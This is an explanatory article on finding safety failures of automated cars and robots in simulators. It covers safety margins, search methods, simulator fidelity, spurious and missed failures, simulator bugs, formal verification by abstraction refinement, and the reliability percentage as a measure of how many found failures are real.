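# How far failures found in simulators can be trusted

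## How a simulator is searched for failures

Falsification is a way of testing cars, robots, aircraft and other machines that act on their own. Engineers run the machine's software in a computer simulation and search for a situation in which it breaks a safety requirement. They use simulation because real-world testing is slow and dangerous. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), showing with statistical confidence that an automated car is about as safe as human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. A change to the software can require new evidence. Failures during road tests also put other people at risk.

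A simulator lets testers recreate a dangerous situation repeatedly and at little expense. But it is a model, so a failure found in it may be spurious, meaning that it would never occur with the real machine. The simulator may also miss failures that the real machine has. Testers therefore need to measure how far the results can be trusted. One measure is the reliability percentage, the share of checked failures that recur in a more accurate simulator or in the physical system.

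*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference on searching simulators for failures. Corso and Moss later co-wrote *Algorithms for Validation* with Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, a textbook that covers much of the same ground.

### A car and a pedestrian

Researchers often use a pedestrian crossing as a test case. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) start a car 55 m from the crossing at 11.2 m/s (25 mph). A pedestrian at the edge of the road, 1.9 m from the middle of the car's lane, sets off at 1.0 m/s. The car's controller is the **system under test**, the system whose safety is in question. This simple controller ignores pedestrians until they are in the street, then brakes as it would for a slow vehicle ahead.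 At its starting speed, the car takes about 4.9 seconds to reach the crossing. By then the pedestrian is 3 m past the middle of the lane, so they do not collide. Testers want to know whether a change in the pedestrian's pace or an error in the car's measurements could cause a collision.

A **scenario** is one setting of everything the tester can vary. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes its version of the crossing with three numbers: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the approaching car triggers the pedestrian's walk. The requirement in this example is that the car must never come within 1 m of the pedestrian while the car is moving. The **oracle** is the rule that determines, from the record of a simulated run, whether the run passes or fails. A scenario that ends in a fail is a **counterexample** to the claim that the car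 always meets the requirement.

Corso and colleagues limit safety requirements to statements that some bad event will not occur. This is useful because a single run is enough to prove a violation. A requirement that a car eventually reach its destination is harder to refute, because however long the run lasts, the car might still get there.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Pass or fail results alone guide a search poorly because they don't show how close a run came to failing. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from a pedestrian. It passes whether it stops 20 m away or drives by at a distance of 1.1 m, but the second run is clearly the better place to look for failures. The **safety margin**, or robustness value, is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when the run breaks it, and its size shows by how much. Here the margin is the closest distance minus 1 m, which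 gives 19 m for the first run and 0.1 m for the second.

Most requirements have several parts, and Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, give the standard rules for combining them. Suppose the car must stay at least 1 m away *and* keep below 13.4 m/s (30 mph). In one run it comes within 1.4 m and peaks at 11.2 m/s, so the two margins are 0.4 and 2.2. "And" takes the minimum:

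min(0.4, 2.2) = 0.4

The joint requirement fails if either part fails, so it has only as much slack as the part with less. In a second run, the car passes at 0.6 m with the same top speed, so the two parts have slack of −0.4 and 2.2. The minimum is −0.4, which marks the run as a failure. Averaging them would give 0.9 and hide the failure.

"Or" takes the maximum, because either part alone is enough. The oracle of Sorokin and colleagues needs an "or": a pedestrian may walk past the bumper of a stationary car at 0.6 m without anything having gone wrong. At each moment, then, the car must be at least 1 m away *or* standing still. Let standing still mean a speed below 0.1 m/s, with a margin of 0.1 minus the speed. For the stationary car and for a car rolling by at 3 m/s, both 0.6 m from the pedestrian, the results are:

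stationary: max(−0.4, 0.1) = 0.1

rolling: max(−0.4, −2.9) = −0.4

"Not" reverses the sign of the margin. "Always" is in effect an "and" over every moment of the run, so it takes the margin's lowest value.

A weakness of these sums is that they combine metres with metres per second. Corso and colleagues point out that variables with large values can dominate the result, and that rescaling them requires ranges the tester may not know in advance. Two testers who scale speed differently will agree on which runs fail, because rescaling does not change the sign, but they may rank the near misses differently and so direct the search differently.

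### Minimising the margin

With a margin in hand, falsification becomes a problem of minimisation. Write e for a scenario, ξ(e) for the run that the simulator produces from it, and ρ for the margin of that run. The task is to

find the e that minimises ρ(ξ(e)), and report a counterexample whenever ρ(ξ(e)) < 0.

The search treats everything between e and ρ as a black box. It puts a scenario in and gets a number out, without any knowledge of the controller's internals. Formal verification instead reasons about a mathematical model of the system. It can prove that no failure exists, but it considers every possible execution and so has difficulty with large systems, including controllers built on big neural networks. Falsification can handle larger systems but cannot prove that no failure exists, so *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) classes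 it as a form of safety assessment. Plain falsification accepts any counterexample, however unlikely, which distinguishes it from two related tasks that Corso and colleagues define: finding the *most likely* failure and estimating the *probability* of failure.

Testing every scenario is impractical even with three inputs. A grid with 100 values for each input contains a million scenarios. At the 30 seconds per test that Sorokin and colleagues needed in their more detailed simulator, testing them all would take 347 days and still miss the scenarios between grid points. If the pedestrian can change pace during the run, with only two choices at each of 50 time steps, there are 2⁵⁰ possible walks, or about a quadrillion. Testers therefore run only a sample of scenarios, and they usually use earlier results to choose which to run next.

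Unlike the other methods, **random sampling** draws each scenario without regard to the last. It needs no margin, and if the draws follow the frequencies of real traffic, the share that fails estimates the probability of failure. But it is slow to find rare failures. If one scenario in 10,000 fails, a tester should expect about 10,000 runs before the first counterexample, which would take three and a half days at 30 seconds per run. Mature systems often have failures this rare.

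**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of scenarios and combines the dangerous ones to produce new ones. For the pedestrian crossing, Sorokin and colleagues start with 20 scenarios spread across the permitted ranges. They pick parents in small tournaments that favour dangerous outcomes, recombine the parents' numbers, and make small random changes. A new scenario might have the car speed of one parent and the pedestrian distance of the other. They simulate the offspring, keep the most critical scenarios, and repeat until time runs out. Using only the detailed simulator, they ran an average of 360 tests in three hours, about 76 of which were failures. Some of these failures share a fault, since offspring resemble their parents. Sorokin and colleagues also grouped the failures from all the methods they compared into clusters of similar behaviour, and this search had reached 60% of the clusters.

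**Bayesian optimisation** suits simulations that take so much computing time that the tester can run only a few. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins measured so far, then uses the model to predict the margin for each untried scenario and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function gives untried scenarios higher scores where the predicted margin is low or the uncertainty is high. The tester simulates the scenario with the highest score, adds the result to the data and refits the model. Shahrooei and colleagues use entropy search, which scores a run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about where the lowest margin lies. The basic method is hard to apply to scenarios with many inputs, so researchers have devised variants for them.

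**Reinforcement learning** builds the scenario while the simulation runs. A learned policy takes the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian, and chooses the next disturbance, which may be a change in the pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the car's measurements. Adaptive stress testing, the method that Koren and colleagues use, rewards the policy at each step with the logarithm of that disturbance's probability and imposes an infinite penalty if time runs out without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest reward is the most likely failure. A pedestrian who hesitates slightly therefore scores better than one who sprints at the car. The method can need many simulation steps, and it took 44,800, or about 900 full runs, to find its first failure when run directly in the finer of two versions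 of the crossing. Corso and colleagues add that the training can be complex and sometimes brittle.

Other search methods, borrowed from robot path planning, grow a tree of partial runs into states that no earlier run has reached. A guide from the Stanford AI Lab describes one such search, which found complicated movements of the car in front that made an adaptive cruise control fail. Ordinary sampling would rarely have produced these movements.

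### Low and high fidelity

Every guided search moves toward wherever the *simulated* margin is lowest, whether the car or the simulator is the cause. Its results therefore depend on the simulator's **fidelity**, which is how closely the simulator reproduces the sensing, dynamics and surroundings that affect the verdict. A simulator can reproduce one of these well and another badly.

Shahrooei and colleagues distinguish three kinds of simulator fidelity. Model fidelity concerns the equations of motion, such as those for how the car responds to the brake. Sensor fidelity concerns what the car perceives, and environmental fidelity concerns outside influences such as weather. Koren and colleagues compare a crossing simulated in time steps of 0.5 seconds with one in time steps of 0.1 seconds. At 11.2 m/s the car moves 5.6 m in the longer step and 1.1 m in the shorter, so a simulator that checks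 distances only at each step can miss the moment of closest approach. In another comparison they round every quantity in the simulation to one decimal place to imitate cruder dynamics. In a third they switch off the filter that smooths the car's noisy measurements of the pedestrian.

Sorokin and colleagues ran the crossing in two simulators with the same driving software, Autoware Mini, which the University of Tartu uses on a real Lexus. One was CARLA, a detailed and widely used driving simulator. The other was a lightweight simulator that comes with Autoware Mini.

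| | Light simulator | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| What the software receives about obstacles | Their true positions | Simulated LiDAR (laser ranging) data, in which it must detect them |
| How the car moves | "Bicycle model": two wheels in line, without the forces | Rigid-body physics |
| Average time per test | 16 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Average tests in three hours | 663 | 360 |

The light simulator leaves out pedestrian detection. A car that brakes perfectly when it knows where everyone is will pass, even if its detector would have missed a person in the laser data.

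How much longer a test takes in a detailed simulator than in a simple one varies widely. For a motorway lane change, Sorokin and colleagues measured about 80 seconds per test in a flat, two-dimensional simulator and 320 seconds in one with photorealistic scenes and deformable vehicles. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) reports over 24 seconds for a single drone flight in full simulation, and under half a second in a reduced model that keeps only the behaviour relevant to one requirement. Koren and colleagues connected their search to DriveSim, an industrial simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, where 4,060 steps took 10 hours, or about nine seconds a step. At that rate, the 44,800 steps of their direct search would have taken more than four and a half days. They avoided this by searching a faster simulator first and using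 the failure found there as a starting point in DriveSim.

Whether a simulator counts as high-fidelity depends on what it is compared with. Koren and colleagues used one version of the crossing as the high-fidelity simulator in their early experiments, then as the low-fidelity one in a later experiment, after they had built another with simulated LiDAR. Lambertenghi and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of its reference system, which is the more accurate simulator or physical machine used as the standard. Because fidelity is judged on selected properties, excellent camera images are no evidence that a simulator's tyre model is good.

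A simulator labelled high-fidelity can still differ from reality. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small physical car and a simulator that they describe as high-fidelity. They rebuilt the laboratory track in the simulator from measured lane markings, covered the virtual floor with high-resolution photographs of the real one, and gave the virtual depth sensor the same resolution as the physical one. The car's behaviour still varied less in tests run purely in the simulator than it did in reality, because the simulated dynamics were too ideal.

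## Why a simulator's verdict can be wrong

A simulated car never moves exactly as a physical one does, but many of the differences are harmless. If the car stops 6 m from a pedestrian in the simulator and 5 m away on the road, both runs meet a requirement to stay at least 1 m away. What a tester needs is the right verdict. To check it, the tester runs the same scenario in the simulator and in the reference system and compares the results. There are four possible outcomes:

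| | Reference system passes | Reference system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator passes** | Both pass | Missed failure |
| **Simulator fails** | Spurious failure | Both fail |

A **spurious failure** wastes effort because testers investigate a fault that does not exist and a guided search runs more tests near it. Sorokin and colleagues consider a **missed failure** more serious because a real fault stays in the car. It also misdirects the search, which moves elsewhere because the simulator reports a comfortable margin. They reran in CARLA a sample of pedestrian crossings that had passed in their light simulator, and 20% were missed failures.

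Whether a failure is labelled real or spurious depends on which simulator is used as the reference. Sorokin and colleagues treat CARLA as correct, but CARLA has errors too. If it wrongly passes a scenario, a tester will dismiss a real failure found in the other simulator as spurious. And if the pedestrian in both simulators never looks at the traffic, both may show a collision that would rarely happen on a real street.

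### Time steps and motion

A simulator moves time forward in steps, and it has to assume something about what happens within each step. Suppose a car travelling at 11.2 m/s brakes at a constant 5 m/s². It really stops in 11.2² / (2 × 5) = 12.5 m. Now suppose a simulator uses steps of 0.5 seconds and moves the car at whatever speed it had at the start of each step. The car is slowing all the time, so this carries it too far:

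0.5 × (11.2 + 8.7 + 6.2 + 3.7 + 1.2) = 15.5 m

If the simulator uses the speed at the end of each step instead, the car stops too soon:

0.5 × (8.7 + 6.2 + 3.7 + 1.2 + 0) = 9.9 m

A real car would stop 2 m short of a pedestrian standing 14.5 m ahead, but the simulated car hits the pedestrian if the simulator uses the speed at the start of each step, which is a spurious failure. A real car would hit a pedestrian standing 11 m ahead, but the simulator misses this failure if it uses the speed at the end of each step, because the simulated car then stops 1.1 m short. Steps of 0.1 seconds produce stopping distances of 13.1 m and 12.0 m, so both methods give the right verdict for both pedestrians. Better integration formulas reduce the error further.

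Long time steps also limit what can happen in a run. In the coarse version of Koren and colleagues' crossing, the pedestrian can change pace only ten times, compared with 50 in the finer version. A collision that depends on a brief hesitation may be impossible in the coarse version. Sorokin and colleagues chose a step of 0.15 seconds for CARLA after some trials, so even in their detailed simulator, a car at 11.2 m/s moves 1.7 m each step.

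If a simulator's equations of motion are wrong, its verdict can be wrong however small its time steps are. The "bicycle model" in the lightweight simulator leaves out forces, so the simulated car always goes where its wheels point. A swerve that would make a real car skid into the next lane succeeds in the simulator, and the tester misses the failure.

Rounding is a cruder simplification. Suppose a simulator rounds every position to the nearest 10 cm after each 0.1-second step. A pedestrian who slows to 0.4 m/s should advance 4 cm per step, but rounding removes those 4 cm each time, so the pedestrian stands still for the rest of the run. At 0.6 m/s, the pedestrian should advance 6 cm per step, but rounding makes this 10 cm, so they cross at 1 m/s. Rounding can therefore remove some collisions and create others.

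Sometimes the simulator leaves out part of the machine. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, studied a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target on a table. Their simulator models the contact between the arm's round tip and the block, and between the block and the table. It does not model the arm itself, whose joints and motors limit how the real tip can move, and the real arm failed in ways that had not appeared in simulation. A predictor built from simulation alone found the real failures with 11% accuracy, compared with 89% for one that also used a limited number of hardware runs.

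Parashar and colleagues added random disturbances to the simulated motion and the position estimates, at levels that experts thought large enough to cover those on the real machine. Such noise can expose a controller that only just succeeds, but it cannot make up for an arm missing from the simulated model. They therefore used their hardware runs to test scenarios that had looked safe in simulation, because any undiscovered failures would be among them.

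### What the car sees and whom it meets

The light simulator leaves out detection, so it cannot reveal detection failures. Besides the crossing, Sorokin and colleagues tested a slower car cutting in ahead. Six searches in the light simulator, each of about 600 tests, produced no failures that CARLA confirmed, while searches run entirely in CARLA found 129 on average. The light simulator also has simpler physics, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two simplifications, so it is unclear how many of the missing failures were detection failures.

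Leaving out perception software can produce spurious failures too. When Koren and colleagues switched off the filter that smooths the measurements of the pedestrian, the car chose its acceleration directly from each noisy reading, so one bad reading could cause a mistake that the complete software would have avoided.

Simulating the sensor adds new approximations. In their most detailed version of the crossing, Koren and colleagues gave the car a laser scanner with 30 beams spread over 180 degrees. Neighbouring beams are about 6 degrees apart, so at 45 m, where the car starts, a pedestrian can stand undetected in the gap of nearly 5 m between them. A scanner with more closely spaced beams would detect the same pedestrian earlier, and a collision caused by the late detection might not happen.

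The other people in the scene are models as well. In Sorokin and colleagues' crossing, the pedestrian follows a fixed script once the car triggers them to start walking. Real pedestrians look at the car. Some would stop, which would prevent a collision that the script produces. Others would panic and turn back in the middle of the road, which could cause a collision that the script cannot produce. A more detailed simulator, with better tyres and laser data, would not fix this if it ran the same script.

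Adaptive stress testing favours probable movements, but the probabilities come from another model. If that model underestimates how often sudden reversals happen, the search will rank a realistic failure that involves one below an unrealistic failure.

### Translating the scenario and judging the run

A comparison between two simulators is fair only if both run the same scenario. This can be difficult to arrange because simulators represent roads and keep time differently. For example, a pedestrian may be set to start moving when the car is a certain distance away. If one simulator measures that distance from the car's front bumper and the other from its centre, about 2 m further back, the same setting makes the pedestrian start at different moments.

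Koren and colleagues had to translate failures from coarse to fine simulators. Where the time steps differed, they repeated each action five times, turning one 0.5-second decision into five identical 0.1-second decisions. The simulator with laser data was harder to translate to because it represented measurement noise differently from the simpler simulator, so they set the noise to zero and replayed only the pedestrian's movements. A collision caused by a false reading of the pedestrian's position would then be replayed without that reading, and might not recur even though the fault was real. Koren and colleagues used the replay only as a starting point for another search, so dropping the noise did less harm than it would have in a simple pass-or-fail check.

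Testers can catch some translation errors by comparing the paths that vehicles and pedestrians take in the two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues did this before their experiments, using three measures of distance. One of them, dynamic time warping, matches two paths even if one runs slightly ahead of the other, so it separates a delay from a different route. But if the car itself takes a different path, that may be the difference in fidelity the tester wants to study, so the pedestrian's scripted path is a better test of the translation.

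Even a well-translated scenario can get opposite verdicts when it is close to the failure threshold. In the cut-in test, Sorokin and colleagues count a failure when the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing, falls below 0.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a gap of 2.6 m gives 0.52 seconds and passes, while a gap of 2.4 m gives 0.48 seconds and fails, so an error of 20 cm can reverse the verdict. A scenario this close to the threshold may even get a different verdict when run again in the same simulator.

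A badly chosen threshold can turn a trivial error into a failure. The oracle for the pedestrian crossing treats any speed above zero as movement. If small errors in a physics engine leave a braked car jittering at 0.01 m/s, a pedestrian who walks close past its bumper will trigger a failure. The same scene will pass in a simpler simulator that sets the speed to exactly zero. Allowing speeds up to 0.1 m/s, as in the earlier example, removes this disagreement without hiding any significant danger.

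### Bugs in the simulator

The errors described so far come from deliberate simplifications, but simulators also contain programming mistakes. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined CARLA's collision detector, which many testing tools depend on. In one example, the corner of a car hits the back wheel of a bicycle and knocks the bicycle over, but the detector reports nothing. In an almost identical run, it reports the collision correctly.

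To find more of these cases, Fu and colleagues began with scenarios that were certain to end in a crash, such as a car at 20 m/s behind another at 10 m/s. They changed the angle, speed and distance in small steps, and after each run they checked whether the boxes drawn around the two objects overlapped. They counted an overlap that the detector did not report as an ignored collision. In 36 hours they found 473 such scenarios of ten types. DriveFuzz, an existing tool that starts from safe driving, found 12 of three types when given the same overlap check.

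Boxes can overlap without the objects touching, since the box around a bicycle contains a good deal of empty space, but CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases. The mistake affects common kinds of crash, including a car hitting the vehicle in front. The figure of 473 does not measure how often an ordinary test would miss a collision, because Fu and colleagues were looking for these cases and produced many of them by slightly changing earlier ones.

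If the simulator's collision detector misses a contact, a tool that takes its verdicts from the detector will miss it too. *SimADFuzz* (2024) describes one such tool, which recognises collisions through CARLA's built-in sensor. An oracle based on the distance between the car and the pedestrian would fail the same run whether or not the sensor detected the contact.

A bug in the simulator can also make the car misbehave. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports 34 bugs found while testing two driving systems in CARLA, including three in CARLA itself. CARLA's developers had acknowledged two of those three when the paper was published. The researchers identified the cause of each bug by replaying the recorded run and studying the critical events. Without that step, they could have blamed the driving software for a fault in the simulator.

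Many simulators depend on physics engines, which calculate how objects move and collide, and CARLA runs on an engine made for video games. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 500 clips of physics faults in games and sorted them into 17 categories. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, made up 40%, and collision detection failures 13.2%. Most of the clips came from YouTube, where players post faults that are easy to see and fun to watch. They are unlikely to post subtle faults, such as a car braking 5% too hard, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common each kind of fault is in driving simulators.

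Automatic checks catch only some of these faults. Li and colleagues mixed the faulty clips with 500 normal ones and tested whether several systems, including large AI models that can interpret video, could tell them apart. The best was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing an engine directly can reveal less visible mistakes. *PHYFU* (2023) reports wrong results in simulations of balls and walls, where the physical laws are simple, as well as 23 crashes in one engine. Wrong results are harder to notice than crashes because the test keeps running and records a pass or fail as usual.

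### Controllers that learned in another simulator

Two simulators can disagree because the controller learned to drive in only one of them. Suppose a neural network learns to keep its lane in a simulator where the painted lines are always bright white, then drifts off the road in a second simulator with duller paint. Both simulators may reproduce their scenes well, but the network has learned to depend on the brightness of the paint. Whether the failure matters depends on how the paint looks on real roads.

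Testing the network only in the simulator where it trained is likely to miss failures, because it performs best there, including in situations where it exploits the simulator's errors. When testing in a new simulator, it helps to run the network through easy scenarios first. If it cannot follow an empty, straight road there, its failure at a difficult pedestrian crossing is weak evidence that the crossing caused the failure.

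The simulator that Parashar and colleagues used for their robot arm left out the arm itself, and the robot also had this problem because its controller had learned in that simulator. Controllers other than neural networks are affected too. Their second machine was a small racing car with a classical controller, which calculated steering and speed commands from a simplified model of the car. It also failed on the hardware in ways that had not appeared in simulation, and the predictor built from simulation alone was 36% accurate.

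### A search for failures also finds errors

A simulator can be right about almost every scenario and still mislead a search. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 safe scenarios, each with a true margin of 2 m. The simulator reports the true margin plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7 m.

A safe scenario appears to fail only if its error is below −2 m, which is 2 / 0.7 = 2.86 standard deviations below the average. The probability of this is 0.0021, so the simulator misjudges about 0.2% of scenarios. But the search reports the *lowest* margin it found, and that margin is a false failure unless all 1,000 scenarios escape a large error. The chance that at least one does not escape is

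1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The lowest margin will typically be around −0.25 m, although every true margin is 2 m. More searching makes this worse. With 100 scenarios the chance of a false failure is 19%, and with 10,000 it is practically certain.

A search for the most dangerous scenario also selects for simulator error. Among scenarios with the same true margin, the one that looks most dangerous is the one where the simulator most overstates the danger. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize the most. A tester who measures the simulator's accuracy on randomly chosen scenarios will correctly get 99.8%, but will badly overestimate how far to trust the search's best find.

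The effect is weaker when there is a serious failure to find. If we add one scenario to the 1,000, with a true margin of −1 m and the same kind of error, it will have the lowest simulated margin about 84% of the time. Selection is therefore most troublesome for a mature system, which has few real failures left, so the lowest simulated margin is more likely to result from simulator error.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a simulator's brakes are too weak, they are too weak in every scenario that involves braking. If all 1,000 scenarios share a single error, the chance of a false failure is only 0.2%, but when it happens all 1,000 fail together. If half of the error's variance is common to all the scenarios and half is independent, the chance that the lowest margin is false is about 22%, lower than with fully independent errors. The expected number of false failures is still about two,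 but when there are any, there are nine or ten on average. Ten similar failures are then much weaker evidence than they seem, because one error may have caused them all.

Those figures assume that the tester chooses scenarios without looking at earlier results. A guided search uses earlier results to choose new scenarios, so correlated simulator errors can steer it. If errors are independent, a low margin in one scenario gives no information about the errors in neighbouring scenarios. But suppose the simulator makes wet roads too slippery, and more so as the rain gets heavier. More rain then lowers the margin, so the search keeps adding rain, and an evolutionary search breeds new scenarios from the wettest ones. Sorokin and colleagues describe this danger as a search chasing a spurious signal. They also note that the search discards promising scenarios where the simulator is too optimistic.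 The failures a search reports therefore come disproportionately from scenarios where the simulator is too pessimistic.

### The guarantee that formal verification gives

Formal verification also uses simplified models, but it can ensure that their only errors are false alarms. It does this with a model that **over-approximates** the system, meaning that the model allows everything the system can do and possibly more. If no run of the model breaks the requirement, no run of the system does either. A run of the model that does break the requirement may be impossible in the system, in which case it is called a spurious counterexample.

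Consider a car that drives at 11.2 m/s on dry roads and slows to 8 m/s on wet ones. Its brakes provide at least 6 m/s² in the dry and at least 4 m/s² in the wet. A pedestrian stands 14 m ahead and the car must stop at least 1 m short, so it has 13 m. To save work, the verifier uses a model that ignores the weather. In this model the car may have any speed up to 11.2 m/s and any braking from 4 m/s² upwards. The longest stopping distance is

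11.2² / (2 × 4) = 15.7 m

This is more than 13 m, so the model contains a counterexample. But it combines the speed of a dry road with the braking of a wet one, and the detailed description of the car rules out that combination. If the verifier treats dry and wet roads separately, the longest braking distances are 11.2² / (2 × 6) = 10.5 m in the dry and 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 m in the wet. Both are below 13 m, so the requirement holds.

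This procedure is called **counterexample-guided abstraction refinement**, and its best-known account is the 2000 paper of the same name by Edmund Clarke and colleagues. The verifier merges many states of a detailed model into fewer, larger ones and searches the simplified model for a counterexample. If it finds none, the proof is complete. Otherwise, it checks the counterexample against the detailed model. If the counterexample also works there, the failure is real. If not, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier splits the merged states that made it possible and searches again. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar describe the same loop for checking computer programs in their lecture slides, and credit an earlier version to Kurshan and colleagues in 1993.

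Merging states makes large systems manageable. Clarke and colleagues tried their method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, each storing a 0 or a 1, which in principle allows 2⁵⁰⁰ states. A car is harder to check because its speed and position vary continuously, giving it infinitely many possible states. In *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended the method to systems that combine continuous quantities, such as a car's speed, with discrete ones, such as whether it is cruising or braking. Because these systems have infinitely many states, the loop of checking and splitting may never finish.

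The guarantee also covers only the detailed model. If ice reduces the braking to 3 m/s² and the detailed model leaves out ice, the proof still holds for the model, but a real car slides into the pedestrian. The guarantee covers the real car only if the detailed model allows everything the car can do, and no calculation within the model can establish that.

For each scenario, an ordinary simulator uses its designers' best estimates to produce one run, or a few if it includes random noise, rather than trying to cover every possible behavior. A single estimate can make it miss some real failures and report others that would not happen. Suppose the simulated car always brakes at 5 m/s² and so stops from 11.2 m/s in 12.5 m. If it has 13 m to stop, the simulator reports a pass, but a real car with worn brakes that provide only 4 m/s² needs 15.7 m and fails. If it has only 12 m, the simulator reports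 a failure, but a real car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 10.5 m and passes.

Making a simulator pessimistic, for example by giving the car weak brakes, may not provide the one-sided guarantee, because a setting that is pessimistic for one requirement can be optimistic for another. Weak brakes make the car more likely to hit a pedestrian in front of it but less likely to be hit from behind. Verification avoids this problem by considering the whole range of braking at once. Correcting a simulator after a spurious failure carries a similar risk. If an engineer strengthens the simulated brakes to remove one false collision, the change affects every other scenario and may hide a real collision. By contrast, when a verifier splits a merged state, it removes only runs that the detailed model rules out.

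Koren and colleagues first search a fast, less detailed simulator. They hope, without a guarantee, that it contains most of the detailed simulator's failures plus some spurious ones, which would make it behave roughly like an over-approximation. They accept that some failures in the detailed simulator may have nothing similar in the fast one. This matters little for their purpose, which is to find one likely and instructive failure. But they warn that it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total probability of failure, because a search that starts from the fast simulator's failures may never reach the others.

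## The share of found failures that are real

Some of the counterexamples found in a less detailed simulator may be spurious. The **reliability percentage** is the share that are real. Shahrooei and colleagues calculate it by rerunning counterexamples from their less detailed simulators in their most detailed one, then dividing the number of real counterexamples by the total number found. If a search finds 40 failures at the pedestrian crossing and 30 recur in the reference system, the reliability percentage is 30 / 40 = 75%.

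Statisticians and machine learning researchers call this share **precision**. It depends only on how many of the scenarios that fail in the simulator are real failures and how many are spurious.

The percentage helps determine whether a light simulator saves time. Suppose a test takes 16 seconds in a light simulator and 30 seconds in a detailed one, as at the crossing that Sorokin and colleagues used, and one test in five fails in each. Finding a failure in the detailed simulator takes 5 × 30 = 150 seconds, and every failure counts as real. In the light simulator, a failure takes 5 × 16 = 80 seconds to find and another 30 to check in the detailed one, or 110 seconds in total. The light simulator saves time only if more than 110 / 150 = 73% of its failures are real. If the light simulator took 2 seconds per test, finding and checking a failure would take 40 seconds and the break-even point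 would drop to 27%, so it could save time even if most of its failures were spurious.

### Recall, severity and likelihood

**Recall** is the share of the reference system's failures that the simulator also shows. Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 scenarios in both systems, and 40 fail in the simulator, 50 fail in the reference system, and 30 fail in both. Precision is 30 / 40 = 75%, but recall is 30 / 50 = 60%, because the simulator missed 20 failures. If the simulator had shown only one failure, and it was real, precision would be 100% and recall 2%.

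Recall is harder to measure because the tester has to rerun scenarios that passed. There are usually many of these, but the tester can estimate recall from a sample. Suppose a search of 660 scenarios reports 100 failures, of which 60 recur in the reference system. The tester reruns 50 of the 560 passes there, and 10 fail. At that rate, the search missed about 112 failures among the 560 passes, so recall is roughly 60 / (60 + 112) = 35%. This estimate covers only the scenarios that the search visited, so neither precision nor recall accounts for dangerous situations it never reached.

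Two simulators can agree on most scenarios and still have low precision and recall. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in pairs of light and detailed simulators. For Autoware Mini, the simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios, but precision was 6.5% and recall 11.3%. For FrenetiX, the planning software in their motorway test, they agreed on 62.3%, with precision of 9.3% and recall of 25.4%. Most of the agreement came from scenarios that passed in both simulators, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. These figures are rough, and they are hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that missed failures were much more frequent than spurious ones, because precision below recall implies the opposite.

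Neither percentage reflects severity. A car that touches a pedestrian at 0.5 m/s and one that hits a pedestrian at 11 m/s each count as one real failure. The safety margin may not distinguish them either, because if the requirement is to stay 1 m away, both cars have a margin of −1 m.

The reliability percentage doesn't measure how likely a failure is in traffic. A real failure might need a pedestrian to step out at exactly the wrong moment and at an unusual speed. A list with a reliability percentage of 90% could consist of failures that almost never happen, while a list at 30% could include one that happens every week. To estimate risk, the tester also needs to know how often each scenario occurs.

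### Searching several simulators at once

Shahrooei and colleagues made the most direct study of the reliability percentage. They wanted to save computation by using a less detailed simulator without getting so many spurious failures. Their method, multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, selects both the scenario and the simulator for each run. The aim is to find the lowest margin in the most detailed simulator while using that simulator as little as possible.

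The method begins by running many random scenarios in the simulator that uses the least compute. It then reruns some of them in the simulators that use more, so that a few scenarios have a margin from every simulator.

It then fits a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown margins as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A function called a kernel sets the correlation between the margins of two scenarios, which is higher when their inputs are closer. Suppose the model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m for every margin, and a run then gives a margin of 0.5 m. For a neighbouring scenario with a correlation of 0.8, the prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 m, and the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 m. The prediction for a distant scenario hardly changes, because its correlation is near zero.

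With several simulators, the model also has to relate their margins to each other. Shahrooei and colleagues use a linear link plus a gap term:

ρ_high(e) = η × ρ_low(e) + gap(e)

The method estimates the constant η from the data. The gap is a second Gaussian process, so it can vary between scenarios. With three simulators, one equation of this form links low to middle and another links middle to high.

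The gap term can correct shared errors, such as those of a cheap simulator that makes wet roads too slippery. Once the method has run a few rainy scenarios in both simulators, it will estimate a large positive gap for heavy rain. With η = 0.9 and a gap of 1.2 m, a margin of −0.5 m in the cheap simulator becomes

0.9 × (−0.5) + 1.2 = 0.75 m

The model now predicts that this failure is spurious, so the search has less reason to add more rain.

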